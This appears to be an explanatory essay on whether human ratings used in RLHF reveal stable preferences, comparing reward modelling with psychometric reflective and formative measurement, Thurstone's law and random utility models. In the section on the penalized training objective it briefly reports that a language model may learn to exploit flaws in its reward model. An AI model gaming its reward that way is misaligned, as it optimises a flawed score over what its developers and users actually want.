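# Does human feedback reflect preferences, or is it a construct of its own?

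## Human feedback and the preferences it is assumed to reveal

In AI development, human feedback means people's ratings and rankings of an AI model's outputs, and their choices between them. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to compare finished models. In the best-known training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict which answers people will choose, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Developers usually treat each choice as evidence of a preference the person already had. Survey researchers and psychologists have questioned that assumption in their own fields for some sixty years.

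In one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments on many language models, someone asks two models whether they know who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that as of its last update the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions change and a recent source is worth checking. The rater (the person giving the feedback) prefers GPT-4's answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the field, uses this comparison as its running example. The training data keep the prompt, the two answers and a mark for the winner. The rater may have known that Zuma left office in 2018, or may just have liked a full sentence with a caution at the end, but the data would contain the same mark in both cases.

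Other comparisons don't involve a fact that can be checked. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Lambert argues that developers turn to preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder.

### From one click to a trained model

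*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the version of RLHF that later work usually takes as its template. The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into a model that did what users asked. They used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts.

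The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split every ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36 comparisons. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score.

No human takes part in the last step. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In its basic form, the quantity that the algorithm tries to make as large as possible, averaged over prompts and answers, is

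$$r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, π is the probability that the language model in training gives to that answer, and π_ref is the probability that the model gave to it before this step began. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and β sets its weight. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the language model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of getting better. The rater's click now affects training only through the score, which the algorithm applies to many answers that nobody has rated, so a mistake about what the click meant affects training well beyond the original pair.

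Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs. DPO keeps the same theory of what a choice is, because its loss is derived from the penalized objective above and the same formula linking scores to choices. The score is implicit in how far the language model's probability for an answer has shifted.

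OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from one with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This is good evidence that RLHF produces answers that raters choose, but weaker evidence about what their choices express, because the main test was also which answers raters chose.

Much of what raters report is also lost before it reaches the training data. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes an early Anthropic interface with eight grades, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. The researchers still reduced each rating to a binary signal before they trained the reward model. In the experiments that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, raters could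 say that they were unable to compare two options, and the researchers left those cases out of the database. This was sensible for training, but it also removed the cases in which a rater came closest to reporting no preference.

### How choices become scores

Reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice. For answers A and B to the same prompt, with scores *r*_A and *r*_B,

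$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A's score is 1.1 higher than B's. Then *e* to the power −1.1 is about 0.33, and 1 divided by 1.33 is about 0.75, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 75% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 5.1 and 4.0 give the same result as scores of 1.1 and 0. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the odds of a win.

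Nobody observes the scores, so the researchers have to fit them. For each comparison the training loss is

$$-\log P(\text{chosen answer beats rejected answer})$$

and training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss small. With the difference at 1.1, the loss is about 0.29 when the rater picks A and about 1.39 when the rater picks B, so a surprising choice pulls harder on the scores than an expected one. If 100 raters see the pair and 75 pick A, the loss on that pair is smallest when the difference equals the logarithm of 75/25, which is 1.1.

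The score difference in this small case is just the split among the raters, written as log odds. Very different situations can produce the same split, and therefore the same fitted difference of 1.1. Each of the 100 raters might lean slightly towards A and pick it three times out of four. Or 75 of them might always pick A and 25 always pick B. Or most might have no view and pick whichever answer appeared first on the screen. Choice theorists can derive the formula by assuming that each option has a fixed value plus random variation, but a developer can fit it to a table of choices whether or not that assumption is true.

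Christiano and colleagues explicitly treat the reward as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments". Their raters compared one- or two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They also allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people go on making mistakes however large the difference in reward is. With this allowance, a difference of 1.1 predicts that raters choose the higher-scoring option 72.5% of the time, and no difference can predict more than 95%. Departures from the score thus count as error around a true value. In some of their experiments a true value did exist, because a program replaced the rater and chose the clip with more of the task's real reward. The goldfish poems have no real reward to compare with the fitted one.

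### Three assumptions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF data often fail to reflect genuine preferences. They find three assumptions in the standard procedure: that the rater has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining the ratings of people who disagree recovers the true signal.

It is easy to accept that the rater has a preference on the question about the South African president, at least if the rater wants correct answers. This is harder to accept for a routine chatbot greeting, which Ghafouri and colleagues give as a case where the rater has little to base a preference on but must enter something anyway. The goldfish poems probably fall in between, since some people have firm tastes in light verse and others will not have thought about it until they see the two poems.

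Whether the task captures the preference depends on what the raters think they are doing. Ouyang and colleagues instructed their contractors to infer what the user who wrote the prompt intended, and that user was usually a stranger, so the contractors were not simply reporting what they liked themselves. The instructions told them to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore pick a different answer in each setting without a change of mind. At one stage the researchers also asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would later use the output.

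The assumption about combining raters is built into the formula, which has one score per answer and no term for the rater. Liu and colleagues state that the model, in its standard form, assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. The contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but disagreement alone is not evidence against a common signal. If two raters share a score difference of 1.1 and choose independently, the formula predicts that they will agree only 62.5% of the time (both pick A 56.25% of the time and both pick B 6.25%).

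A better test is whether a reward model trained on some raters works for others. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. So the contractors had something in common, which could be a shared preference or the detailed instructions they all worked from. The researchers described the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

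Ghafouri and colleagues say the first two assumptions can hold to different degrees and accept that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet them, especially when one answer is clearly better. They doubt that the assumptions hold for judgments about values, or about unfamiliar and ambiguous cases.

### Terms for talking about measurement

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has terms for describing these problems. A *construct* is the attribute a researcher intends to measure, such as mathematical ability or the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer. An *indicator* is an observed response, such as an answer to one exam question or one click in a comparison, that a researcher uses as evidence about the construct or counts as part of it. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the indicators, such as the score in a reward model.

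The construct and the latent variable are different, though easy to confuse. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to a set of clicks yields scores almost regardless of what the clicks were about, so a developer who calls those scores "helpfulness" is making a claim that the fitting did not test.

*Reliability* is how far repeated or parallel measurements agree. *Validity* is whether a measurement captures the construct it is said to capture. A rater who picks the same poem on Monday and on Friday is reliable, at least on that item. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while the developer (or the next rater) has emotional support in mind. This rater's choices could be perfectly consistent and reflect a real preference, but about a different construct from the one intended. Asking the rater again would not expose the problem. Agreement between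 raters does not establish validity either, since people can agree because they all favor longer answers. The 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT contractors measures reliability across people. It does not establish whether each contractor would repeat a choice a month later, or whether the choices were about helpfulness.

### Where ratings enter in 2026

Developers now use several kinds of reward that don't need a person to rate each answer. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, many developers use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an AI judge assesses an answer on each criterion and the results are combined into a single reward. According to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), training on rubrics is becoming the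 default for open-ended tasks. Both approaches still require judgment about what makes an answer good. A correct proof can be badly explained, and whoever writes a rubric has to choose the criteria and weights.

Developers still use people's ratings alongside these methods. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, gives human feedback a "central role", though it notes that developers have moved well beyond human feedback alone, for instance by generating training data from written specifications of good behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks of its paid crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google (2026) includes human-preference data in a summary of Gemini's training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is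 vaguer, mentioning users' interactions with ChatGPT and data that vendors and professionals create, but not listing preference ratings separately. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from AI judges.

Ratings also determine how models compare in public. On the site Arena, visitors choose between the answers of two models. According to Lambert, Arena reached revenue of about $100 million a year in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to companies.

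### The question and three views of it

When a rater picks one answer over another, the pick may result from a preference the rater already had, or being asked may help create what the developer records. Which is true may depend on whether the rater is judging a factual error or a poem about a goldfish, and on whether we consider one rater over time or a thousand raters at once.

One view is that ratings are noisy effects of a stable preference, which psychometricians call a reflective model. On this view, more ratings and better statistics help estimate the preference more accurately. A second view is that raters start with loose considerations and form a preference while answering, so the wording, order and response format partly determine what they prefer. A third view is that the ratings make up a construct of their own, as in a formative model. On this view, a reward model trained on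 the ratings learns what certain people chose under certain instructions, and there is no underlying preference for it to recover.

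## Reflective and formative measurement in psychometrics

Psychometricians call a measurement model reflective if the construct causes its indicators, as a fever raises the reading on any thermometer. They call it formative if the indicators cause the construct or make it up, as exam marks make up a final grade. Psychologists have mostly assumed reflective models since 1904, when Charles Spearman explained people's scores on several tests by one underlying intelligence. According to *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011), the sociologist H. M. Blalock seems to have been the first to describe formative models, in the 1960s.

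### The two equations

Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, illustrates the reflective model with the autonomy that employees feel they have at work. A questionnaire has items such as "Doing my work in my own way" and "Making my own decisions". Someone who feels free at work will tend to score high on all of them, because the same perception lies behind every answer. For each item *i*,

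$$x_i = \lambda_i\,\xi + \delta_i$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the answer, ξ is the construct, and λᵢ is the item's *loading*, or how strongly the construct affects the answer. The term δᵢ covers everything else that affects the answer, such as odd wording in the item or a moment's inattention.

For the formative model, Edwards uses overall job satisfaction, which researchers sometimes build up from satisfaction with the work itself, pay, coworkers, the supervisor and the chances of promotion:

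$$\eta = \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots + \gamma_n x_n + \zeta$$

The construct, η (eta), is now on the left. Each γ (gamma) is the weight of one indicator, and the residual ζ (zeta) is any part of job satisfaction that the listed items leave out. A raise can increase overall satisfaction through the pay item without changing the employee's opinion of coworkers. The reflective model, by contrast, predicts that if autonomy increases, all the answers about autonomy will tend to rise.

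*Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* (Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant, 2025), a guide for health researchers, uses a similar pair of examples from medical questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions, all meant to measure how severe a person's depression is. The EQ-5D asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, which together are supposed to represent health-related quality of life. A broken leg may worsen someone's mobility score without changing their answer about anxiety, but that wouldn't mean the mobility question was a bad one.

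### Causal indicators and composites

Researchers use "formative" for two things that Bollen and Bauldry think they should distinguish. A *causal indicator* affects something separate from it. In Bollen and Bauldry's example, changing jobs, getting divorced and moving house are causal indicators of exposure to stress. Exposure to stress has other causes too, so the equation needs the residual ζ. Each γ is a claim about how much exposure to stress would rise if the corresponding event happened and the others stayed the same.

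A *composite* has no residual, because it is exactly the weighted sum of its parts:

$$C = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

The weights *w* define the composite, and the analyst can set them all equal or choose them to suit a purpose. The parts need not belong to one concept. A final grade that counts the exam for 60% and coursework for 40% is a composite, and it would make little sense to ask whether 60% is the true effect of the exam on the grade. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* describes formative models in general as "measurement by fiat", because an analyst or other authority decrees which criteria constitute the construct, though the phrase fits composites better than it fits stress.

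Bollen and Bauldry also separate both of these from *covariates*, variables that a researcher has to control for although they don't measure the construct. For instance, some demographic groups may be more exposed to stress than others, but belonging to such a group isn't a measure of stress.

Bollen (2011), in *Evaluating Effect, Composite, and Causal Indicators in Structural Equation Models*, argues that validity applies mainly to causal indicators and much less to composites. A more useful question for a composite is whether its parts and weights serve their purpose.

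The claim that human feedback is formative can mean two things. A rater's impressions of accuracy and tone may cause an overall preference, which is a real state of mind that the developer can misjudge. Alternatively, the developer may define quality as the share of raters who choose an answer. Quality is then a composite, and the share cannot mismeasure it, because quality is defined as that share.

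### What each model implies about the data

The reflective model makes a prediction about correlations that can fail. Suppose four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, that all scores are on a standard scale, and that the error terms are independent of each other. The construct is then the only thing the items have in common, and the correlation between any two items equals the product of their loadings:

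| | Item 2 (0.7) | Item 3 (0.6) | Item 4 (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Item 2 (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Item 3 (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

The four items can form two pairs in three different ways. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same number each time:

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = 0.56 \times 0.30 = 0.168$$
$$r_{13}\,r_{24} = 0.48 \times 0.35 = 0.168$$
$$r_{14}\,r_{23} = 0.40 \times 0.42 = 0.168$$

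The three products are equal because each contains all four loadings once, and 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.168. Psychometricians call this equality the tetrad condition. In a real sample the products will differ a little by chance, and statisticians have developed tests for whether they differ by more than that.

A formative model implies no such pattern, because it takes the correlations among its indicators as given. Suppose satisfaction with pay correlates at 0.6 with satisfaction with promotion, satisfaction with coworkers correlates at 0.5 with satisfaction with the supervisor, and every other correlation is 0.1. The three products are then 0.30, 0.01 and 0.01. One latent variable with independent errors can't produce these correlations, but a formative model is compatible with them and with almost any others.

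The same numbers could also come from a reflective model with two latent variables, one causing the answers about rewards and one causing the answers about people, so they don't show that job satisfaction is formative. A failed tetrad test rules out one particular reflective model, and the researcher then has to find out why it failed.

Low correlations are even weaker evidence that items are formative. Suppose a construct causes the answers to four badly written items, each with a loading of only 0.3. Every correlation among the items is then 0.09, although they are reflective and just measure the construct poorly. Edwards reports that some researchers have concluded from low correlations that their items must be formative. High correlations don't prove that items are reflective either. The five EQ-5D answers might correlate strongly in a group of patients whose illness affects all five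 dimensions, and items can also correlate because they share wording or a response format. Edwards adds that formative indicators could accidentally fit the pattern predicted for reflective ones.

#### Dropping an indicator

Reflective indicators are interchangeable in principle, so dropping one makes the measurement less precise but does not change the construct. In the example with four loadings, the construct accounts for about 75% of the variance in the sum of the answers. This falls to 63% without the item that loads at 0.8, and hardly changes without the item that loads at 0.5.

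If a researcher drops pay from a formative measure of job satisfaction, on the other hand, the remaining score measures something else. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, describes how this can happen gradually. A researcher starts with a broad set of indicators, removes those that correlate weakly with the rest, and ends up with a reliable scale that keeps its original name but covers a much narrower subject. Kruasom calls the result construct drift.

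#### Where the error is

Each reflective indicator has its own error term, so a researcher who averages many indicators can expect much of the error to cancel out. The formative equation has a single residual, which belongs to the construct and represents causes the researcher left out. It does not include errors in recording the indicators, which the equation treats as exact.

Edwards considers it unrealistic to assume that formative indicators are measured without error, even for something as concrete as parental income, which researchers use as an indicator of socioeconomic status. People misremember what their parents earned, or prefer not to say. Ignoring these errors biases the estimated weights.

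#### Identification

A model is *identified* if the data allow only one set of values for its loadings or weights. Four reflective indicators give six correlations for estimating four loadings, which leaves some information to test the model. Three indicators give only three correlations for estimating three loadings, which leaves no information for a test.

A formative model can't be identified from its indicators alone, however many there are. η is unobserved and no observed variable depends on it, so any set of weights fits the data equally well. To identify the model, the researcher has to add at least two outcomes, which are observed variables that η affects directly or indirectly. A single outcome isn't enough because the residual ζ can't be separated from that outcome's own error. With two, the researcher can attribute to ζ whatever the outcomes share beyond what the indicators explain.

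Bollen and Bauldry illustrate such a model with data from the 1991 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. They treat a recent illness that required a doctor, and recent and earlier hospital stays or periods of disability, as causes of people's perception of their own health. The outcomes are self-rated health and satisfaction with one's health.

Researchers don't always have suitable outcomes for a formative model. *Satisfaction with quality of ICU care for patients and families* criticizes the usual reflective treatment of satisfaction questionnaires, arguing that ratings of different aspects of care contribute to satisfaction rather than reflect it. But only the communication part of the study's questionnaire arguably had the reflective indicators that a formative model would ideally use.

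The choice of outcomes also affects what the construct means, because the weights are estimated to best predict those outcomes. Suppose a developer forms "answer quality" from ratings of accuracy and friendliness. Friendliness may get most of the weight if the outcomes are whether users come back and whether they recommend the chatbot, but accuracy probably will if the outcomes are the verdicts of two experts. The developer would call both results "answer quality". Edwards regards this instability as one of the main reasons to avoid formative models.

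### The dispute about formative measurement

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, ask what psychologists must believe about a latent variable to use one. A realist believes that it exists whether or not anyone measures it. A constructivist regards it as a product of the human mind, and an operationalist sees it as only a score calculated from people's answers.

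They argue that only realism makes good sense of what psychologists do. Suppose a test places John above Jane in intelligence. Statistical theory can give the probability that this ranking is wrong, but the ranking can be wrong only if John and Jane have true positions. Operationalists also have trouble with adaptive tests, which give people different questions and still place them on one scale. If a variable were just the score on a certain set of questions, different questions would measure different variables.

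RLHF makes similar assumptions. Christiano and colleagues counted departures from the reward as error, which assumes there is something for a choice to be wrong about. Reward models also put answers on a common scale, even though different raters judged different pairs.

None of this proves that a latent variable exists in a given case, and Borsboom and colleagues say that a model's good fit to the data doesn't prove it either. They cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins, a researcher scored the tosses as test answers, and the data fit the Rasch model perfectly. In that model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty, through the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. Borsboom and colleagues also concede that a constructivist might find another way to make sense of estimation, but they leave that to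 the constructivist.

On their account, realism leads naturally to a reflective model. For example, dominance causes people to agree that they would make a good military leader. Socioeconomic status works the other way, since a raise causes a change in status rather than resulting from one. A formative model suits this case, but it doesn't require status to exist apart from income, education and neighborhood.

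#### The case against

Edwards starts from a similar realism and concludes that researchers should abandon formative models altogether, although in 2000 he still treated them as potentially viable. One of his arguments compares formative scores to double-barreled questions. Survey designers avoid questions such as "Was the answer accurate and friendly?" because a middling reply could mean accurate but cold, friendly but wrong, or fair on both counts. Edwards's own example is a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness to colleagues. Any competent designer would split it into three items, but if the researcher then adds the three scores together, the total is as ambiguous as the original rating.

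Knowing the weights does not fully solve this, because the indicator that varies most will dominate the total. If two uncorrelated indicators have equal weights and standard deviations of 2 and 1, the first contributes 80% of the total's variance.

Edwards also objects to the causal language. If satisfaction with pay is part of job satisfaction, it can't also be a cause of it, since a cause has to be distinct from its effect. And if the indicator is the number someone wrote on a form for their income, it causes very little. The income itself affects the person's social position, and the number is only an imperfect record of it.

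Edwards suggests measuring each facet with its own reflective items, and measuring the overall construct directly with items such as "In general, I am satisfied with my job". Researchers can then study how the facets affect the overall construct. If the overall construct is only a label for its facets, he would drop it and analyze the facets separately.

Guyon (2018), in *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, adds that a psychological attribute must have manifestations that people can perceive, because otherwise nobody would have grounds for ascribing it to anyone. A construct that has causes but no manifestations can't meet this condition. Guyon doesn't deny that exposure to discrimination is real, and accepts that researchers can represent it with an index, but counts only the feeling of being discriminated against as a psychological attribute. Guyon also reports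 that most authors in the debate now reject formative measurement.

#### The case for

Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) accept that they hold a minority view in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators: A Minority Report*, which responds to seven common criticisms of these indicators. The criticisms include that formative constructs don't exist apart from their indicators, that the indicators are causes rather than measures, and that the models unrealistically assume error-free indicators. They argue that critics often fail to distinguish causal indicators from composites, use circular reasoning, or treat problems that affect all indicators as unique to causal ones.

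The distinction answers the objection about parts and wholes in at least some cases. A divorce is not part of stress the way the exam mark is part of the grade, so it can cause stress. The distinction gives less support to calling a composite a measurement, and Bollen and Diamantopoulos mainly defend causal indicators.

The two sides probably disagree less than their titles suggest. In the models Edwards recommends, arrows still run from the facets to the overall construct. He objects to arrows that start from the recorded scores. Both sides can therefore accept that satisfaction with pay helps cause overall satisfaction. They disagree largely about whether a recorded answer can stand in for the thing it records, and whether an account of causes counts as measurement.

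### VanderWeele's alternative

VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, questions the assumption, shared by the standard forms of both models, that the construct is a single quantity. One of his examples is an index of social integration that adds up scores for attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends and marital status. Researchers recorded the index for 76,362 nurses in 1992 and tracked new cases of coronary heart disease among them until 2014. The quarter with the highest scores had a 21% lower rate of the disease than the quarter with the lowest.

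The researchers also looked at the four indicators separately. Nurses who attended religious services more than once a week had an 18% lower rate, but the other indicators showed no clear association. If a single variable called social integration protected people from heart disease, every indicator of it should show some association. VanderWeele acknowledges that other differences between the nurses may explain part of these results, so they are a reason to be cautious about the single variable but don't refute it.

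He finds the same unevenness in the Satisfaction With Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire that psychologists usually treat as reflective. Four of the items are associated with mortality, but there is effectively no evidence that the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", is. For this scale, a formal test he developed with Vansteelandt rejects the claim that all the causal effects come from one latent variable.

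VanderWeele argues that each model is partly right. Researchers build scores from indicators, as in a formative model, but they want to study the reality that gives rise to those indicators, as in a reflective model, though that reality usually has many dimensions. For example, friendships and marriages differ in quality, and even a single question about religious services covers very different services. People develop words and concepts to describe this reality, and researchers turn some of the concepts into constructs, but a construct such as social integration need not correspond to one quantity in the world.

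A single score can still be useful. If the people who use a scale care equally about each item as an outcome, averaging the items is reasonable. If they use the score as a possible cause, VanderWeele offers a more complicated interpretation. An association between the score and a disease can be interpreted as the result of a hypothetical trial in which one group randomly receives underlying circumstances drawn from those found among people with high scores, and the other group receives circumstances drawn from those found among people with low scores. This gives the causal claim a clear meaning, provided the researcher has dealt with confounding, but it doesn't show which circumstances matter.

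VanderWeele's claim that the relevant reality is almost always multidimensional goes further than these examples support, but his practical advice doesn't depend on it. He advises researchers to define a construct before writing the items, and to examine the items one by one even when a model with a single latent variable fits. Franklin and colleagues give similar advice for formative health measures, because a treatment may improve one aspect of health and worsen another.

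### Recent guidance

In a September 2026 article, Kruasom leaves the dispute between Edwards and Bollen open and asks researchers to say, for each construct, whether it exists beyond the chosen indicators, how the model represents causes they left out, and what evidence could show that they are wrong. They should then write down the equations and check that the model is identified before they assess its fit. Fit comes late because models with quite different meanings can imply the same correlations. Kruasom argues for this framework without presenting new data, and nobody has yet shown that following it leads to better measures.

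Kruasom's main useful point is that a construct's name doesn't determine its model. Socioeconomic status could be a latent social position with several observable effects, a composite of resources, or a position that resources cause and that in turn affects how people see their own standing. Service quality, another of Kruasom's examples, is close to what chatbot developers try to measure. A customer's overall impression of a service may influence their ratings of its reliability and responsiveness, which suggests a reflective model. A manager deciding where to spend money may instead combine those ratings into an index. "Helpfulness" could be modeled either way, depending on what the developer means to claim.

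### Three levels for human feedback

The right model can also depend on whether the ratings differ within one person or between people. Borsboom and colleagues imagine a test question that 70% of people at a certain level of intelligence answer correctly. Each of these people might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% of them might always get it right and the other 30% never. One round of testing can't distinguish these cases, and the 75-to-25 vote between two chatbot answers was ambiguous in the same way.

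Borsboom and colleagues argue that a model of differences between people doesn't describe what goes on inside any of them. They cite simulations in which each person had a different structure of latent variables, yet a model with one or two latent variables fit the whole group's data very well. By the same reasoning, a reward model's accuracy in predicting pooled choices is weak evidence that any particular rater has the preference the model represents.

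Some constructs may work the same way within a person as they do between people. A person's mood, for example, may change from week to week along the same dimension on which people differ from each other. Borsboom and colleagues call such constructs *locally homogeneous*. Other constructs are *locally heterogeneous*, with a different structure in different people. A very stable trait may be *locally irrelevant*, which means it distinguishes people from each other but explains none of the variation within one person. Borsboom and colleagues regret that psychologists usually don't know which kind of construct they are studying.

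The question arises at three levels in human feedback. At the lowest level, one rater judges the same pair of answers several times, and the repeated choices are the indicators. In the reflective model, a lasting preference causes every choice, and occasional reversals are error. But the rater might instead form a new preference each time, and the average of the choices would then summarize several preferences rather than measure a lasting one.

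When many raters judge the same output, each rater is an indicator. If the output has a quality that affects all of their judgments, some raters will track it more closely than others, and leaving one out makes the measurement slightly less precise. If the group's verdict is a tally, as in an election, leaving someone out changes the group whose verdict is being measured. Low agreement doesn't show which account is right, because careless raters could produce it as easily as raters with different tastes.

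At the remaining level, a rater scores one output on several attributes, such as accuracy, clarity and tone. These scores may make up the rater's overall judgment, and a rubric with fixed weights defines the overall score as a composite of them. But a rater who likes an answer may also give it higher marks for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. In that case, the overall judgment causes the scores. Both could happen in the same dataset, or even in the same rater on different days.

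The answers can differ between these levels. Two people with firm and opposite tastes in light verse may choose different goldfish poems, each picking the same one every time. A reflective model then fits each person separately, although no shared preference lies behind their votes. A wrong answer about the South African president could move nearly all informed raters' scores in the same direction, which makes a common cause plausible across raters. Each rater's overall score may still be a sum of separate judgments about accuracy, tone and length.

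## The view that ratings are noisy effects of a stable preference

The mathematics behind the reflective view of ratings dates back to Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. These qualities, like the merits of a goldfish poem, have no physical unit and no answer key.

### Thurstone's law and the random utility tradition

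Thurstone started from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions won't always pick the same one. Thurstone supposed that the excellence a person sees in a sample varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value, and that the person picks whichever sample looks better at the time. If the two common values are far apart, the variation rarely reverses the order. If they are close, it often does. The share of choices that a sample wins therefore gives the distance between the two:

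$$S_A - S_B = z_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

*S* is a sample's place on the scale, and *z* is the share of choices favoring A, converted to standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 75% becomes 0.67. Each σ measures how much one sample's perceived excellence varies, and ρ is the correlation between the perceived excellence of the two samples. If both samples vary equally and independently, a 75% share puts A about 0.95σ above B.

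The correlation matters because a judge in a generous mood may see more merit in both samples, while a very good sample may make the one beside it look worse. Thurstone thought it safe to ignore these effects for complex material such as handwriting, but he said nobody should assume equal variation without an experimental test. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three samples, of which B varies more than A, and C more than B. People prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B just as often, yet B and C are one and a half times as far apart as A and B. The share of choices measures distance only relative to the noise, and a standard reward model would give both pairs the same difference in score.

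Economists took up the idea in the 1970s, mainly through Daniel McFadden, who drew on Thurstone and on a 1959 theory of choice by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) explains that Thurstone and Luce thought an individual's choice was itself probabilistic. McFadden instead treated each person's choice as determined and used randomness to represent what the analyst doesn't know about that person. Both interpretations fit the 75-to-25 vote between two chatbot answers.

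McFadden tested the approach on BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. Before it opened, his team surveyed travelers and forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of trips to work. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. The test was hard because nobody had yet chosen BART when the team fitted the model. But McFadden admitted in Access Magazine that they were partly "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus, so the accurate total doesn't show that the model was right about individuals.

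### From fixed values to the Bradley–Terry formula

A *random utility model* gives each option a fixed value plus random variation. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) writes the usual RLHF assumption this way, with a separate set of values for each rater. When a rater compares answers A and B, their momentary impressions are

$$u_A = r_A + \varepsilon_A, \qquad u_B = r_B + \varepsilon_B$$

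and the rater picks A if *u*_A is larger. With *d* for the difference *r*_A − *r*_B, this happens whenever ε_B is less than ε_A + *d*.

Now suppose that each ε independently follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel variable is below some number *t* is

$$F(t) = e^{-e^{-t}}$$

If ε_A happens to equal *t*, the rater picks A with probability *F*(*t* + *d*). To get the overall probability, we average this over all values of *t*, weighting each by its density, which is the derivative of *F*:

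$$P(\text{A}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-e^{-(t+d)}}\; e^{-t} e^{-e^{-t}}\,dt = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\, e^{-e^{-t}(1+e^{-d})}\,dt$$

Substituting *s* for *e* to the power −*t* leaves an elementary integral:

$$P(\text{A}) = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-s(1+e^{-d})}\,ds = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Each step assumes something about the rater. A fixed *r*_A requires the rater to value the answer equally on Monday and Friday, and equally whether it appears next to a good answer or a bad one. Independence means that chance variations in the rater's impressions of the two answers are unrelated. A generous mood that raises both impressions by the same amount does no harm because it cancels out of the comparison, but contrast between the answers does not cancel. The chance variation must also be new each time the rater sees the pair, so a rater who remembers the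 first choice and repeats it will appear to have a stronger preference than they do.

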